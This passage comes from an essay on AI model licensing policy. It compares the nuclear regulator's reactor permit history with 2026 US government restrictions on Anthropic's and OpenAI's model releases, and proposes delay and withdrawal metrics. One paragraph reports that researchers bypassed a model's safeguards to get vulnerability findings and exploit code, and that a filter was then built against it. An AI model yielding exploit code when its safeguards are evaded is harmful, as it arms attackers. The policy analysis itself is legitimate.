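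The main risk is extra cost for the reactor and delay for the AI models. The leading developer can absorb a 60 per cent cost increase or a three-month review without much trouble, but a review as long as its model's commercial life would destroy the model's entire value. After a 27-month freeze, a finished reactor would still be worth about 1.05 times its cost, but any finished model would be worthless.

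That would still not be a permanent halt. A developer that expects to earn ten times its costs will train another model as soon as it believes the next approval will come in time. It would give up only if it expected the review to last longer than the useful life of every new model.

These figures overstate the developer's likely return. A model probably earns most in its first months, before rivals catch up. If its earnings fall steadily to zero over the year, the first three months bring in 44 per cent of the total, and a three-month wait leaves the leading developer with 5.6 times its cost instead of 7.5. The tenfold return is also an assumption, and a real developer has to pay for failed models with the earnings from successful ones.

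Margins can also shrink. Suppose expected earnings fall by four-fifths, so that the leading developer's model is worth only twice its cost. The 60 per cent cost increase then reduces the ratio of value to cost to 1.25, and adding a three-month wait reduces it to 0.94. Rules that do little harm during a boom could therefore stop deployment afterwards, especially if the authority seldom removes old requirements. Judging the rules by how developers coped during the boom would miss this risk.

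### What did the US government do in 2026?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the US system "de facto" licensing. He points out that the government has not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders still cannot tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

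The system grew out of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer, since that release is limited. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

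Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

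According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested several less capable models and found that they could do the same.

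Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The limited release began on 26 June. The government had to approve each customer, and there were about 20 at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step but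 wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it should not become "the long-term default". The broad release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Officials contradicted each other about whether the government had approved any AI models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, a White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

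In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. His main reason is that the order against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also describes the June actions as a de facto licensing scheme.

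They are right that the government controlled a developer's release dates. But this still falls short of a single licensing authority. The National Security Agency sets the threshold, a centre in the Commerce Department tests models, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and White House offices negotiated with OpenAI. Conner notes that Congress has not explicitly authorised any of this.

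### Do the events of 2026 support either explanation?

These episodes fit the cost-and-demand explanation, but they are a very weak test of it because the delays were so short. Both companies accepted the restrictions, kept pressing for a full release and got one within three weeks. In the earlier example, 19 days is about 5 per cent of a model's commercial life, and losing it would reduce even the smaller developer's return only from 1.30 to 1.23 times its cost. Both explanations predict that a product would survive a loss that small.

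The way the rules changed seems to fit the regulation explanation better. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before the release, and the order came three days after it, so the order was in effect a backfit. Like the utilities that gave in to NRC staff in the 1980s, Anthropic made a change it thought unnecessary, presumably because arguing would have kept its model off the market longer.

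Anthropic warned at the time that the same standard, applied to every developer, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound if the standard was that nobody may find a way around the safeguards. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build a model that meets that standard. A regulator that insisted on it would eventually have to withdraw every advanced model. The government instead accepted a filter against one technique.

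The June order also shows the limits of the cost-and-demand prediction, since popularity evidently does not prevent a government from stopping a product. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the government still got it withdrawn within hours. Popularity may make a product harder to keep off the market, but it is unclear whether commercial pressure or the new filter did more to end the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce", so the government could well force another withdrawal.

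The cost-and-demand prediction also includes foreign competition, because customers who can't get an American model may buy a Chinese one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published on the day the controls on Fable 5 ended, warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Restrictions of two or three weeks were probably too short for many customers to switch.

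The best evidence of how much delay a leading developer can tolerate is Anthropic's voluntary delay of its latest model. On 30 November the company announced that it was holding the model back for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, more than twice as long as the government had kept Fable 5 off the market. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of the model and might extend the delay in January. A company near break-even would be unlikely to volunteer for this. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that it would not hold back while competitors overtook it, so it may not be willing to wait much longer alone.

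### Who would a secret standard stop first?

The combined reading predicts that smaller developers would give up first, and secrecy makes this more likely. The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

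The largest companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Stan (2026) concludes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favors incumbents. A developer expecting to earn ten times its costs can guess at the standard, sometimes guess wrong, and still expect a profit. But if the expected return is only 1.3 times costs, even a one-in-four chance of refusal means losing money on average. The NRC was more open, even during its permit freeze, when it asked the public to comment on its options.

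A halt could therefore begin unevenly, with the leading companies releasing models as usual while others stop trying. It would be easy to miss, because most customers would notice only that they had fewer companies to choose from. Nobody seems to have counted how many small developers the 2026 restrictions have deterred, and the number may be zero.

Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one party's national committee but not the other's, or blocking one company's model while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was in fact dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

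### Which design choices does each explanation favour?

Anyone who blames regulation for the reactor halt should want the authority to judge a model by the rules in force when the developer applied, unless it discovers a danger serious enough to make the model unsafe. The NRC's backfit rule similarly distinguishes adequate protection from improvements beyond it. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to decide whether the Amazon technique made Fable 5 unsafe or only less safe than it could be.

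Because AI hazards change quickly, keeping the rules fixed during a review would be a serious problem if the review took a year. A six-week review would keep them fixed for only six weeks, and the new rules would apply to the next applicant.

Deadlines matter most on the combined reading, because a delay that a reactor would survive can leave a model worthless. If a model is approved automatically when the authority misses a deadline, an overworked official may refuse it on the last day to be safe. If missing the deadline has no consequence, it is only a target. It might be better for the authority to publish its reasons and ask a court for more time. The clock should also start when the developer applies. At Clinch River the NRC's clock started about two months after the application, and a gap like that would cost the developer in the example a sixth of its model's earnings.

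The two explanations differ most on whether the authority should have a duty to weigh benefits. If the NRC was too cautious because nobody blamed it for deaths from coal, a duty to count the benefits lost to delay would correct the bias. If the danger is instead an authority that can't refuse a popular product, the same duty would weaken the authority, because the benefits of a model with millions of customers are large and easy to see, while experts disagree about the chance of a disaster.

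One compromise is to refuse a license to any model above a set limit of catastrophic risk, whatever its benefits, and to weigh benefits only for models below that limit. This copies the NRC's rule, but it would be harder for an AI authority to apply because there would be no agreed way to measure the risk.

Both explanations support having a way to reopen refusals, but it has to be fast. A model with a one-year life would lose three-quarters of its earnings to a nine-month refusal like Byron's. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever a president restricts a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the president. Courts can act within days when necessary, but Congress rarely can, so its power to overrule would probably matter more for lasting restrictions than for a single product.

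Anthropic got its models back in 19 days by negotiating, without a formal appeal. That is faster than most courts act, and it happened while the company was fighting the Defense Department over a separate designation as a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic could immediately assign engineers and lawyers to the problem, and a smaller company might not have managed it.

People who want AI held back, and who think demand decides what gets built, need an authority with a clear power to refuse licences. Amodei has called for binding rules, modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, that would require frontier models to pass technical tests as aircraft do. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's legislative proposal would let a government agency block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

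The proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and are also large in other ways, such as generating over $500 million from AI. The combined reading supports a threshold like this because it exempts the developers closest to breaking even. But it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic is proposing these rules for its own industry, although they would bind Anthropic too.

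By November Amodei was also talking about pauses in training. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a new law to let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei preferred this to limiting the computing power available for AI research, because a developer could end the pause by building better safeguards. A pause before training should also be easier for a developer to bear than a late refusal, because it has not yet spent the money for training and still earns revenue from its existing models.

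### Which figures would show that a halt was forming?

An authority that counted only its refusals would have missed the reactor halt. Four other figures would have been more useful, and an AI authority could collect all of them.

| Figure | What it was for reactors | What would be worrying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications withdrawn | 28 units awaiting permits dropped from 1979 to 1983, none refused | A rise in withdrawals while similar models sell well abroad |
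| Review time | About two years for a permit in 1976, four to nine years for later combined licences | Reviews lasting a large part of a model's commercial life |
| Rule changes during review or construction | About 17 new regulatory guides a year from 1971 to 1978 | Many applicants facing requirements that did not exist when they applied |
| Approved but unused | 12 of the 14 reactors licensed from 2012 to 2018 never started or abandoned | Many approved models that nobody releases |

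If developers leave approved models unused, the likely problem is weak demand or high running costs, and faster reviews would not help much. Withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a developer might withdraw a model that nobody wants and blame the wait. But if a similar model is selling well in a country with lighter rules, weak demand is probably not the reason for the withdrawal.

These figures all omit developers that never apply, and the NRC had no applications for new reactors during most of its three decades without an approval. An authority would need to track plans as well as applications, perhaps by asking developers each year which large training runs they have started, postponed or dropped. It should publish the answers separately for large and small developers, since small ones would probably disappear first.

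The figures should also cover several years before the authority opens. Only records from before 1975 show that the downturn in reactor orders began before the NRC opened. Without similar records for AI, nobody could tell whether a new authority had caused a fall in applications or had opened at the end of a boom.

The United States keeps no such public record. Outsiders know only from the companies' announcements that Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and that GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13 days.
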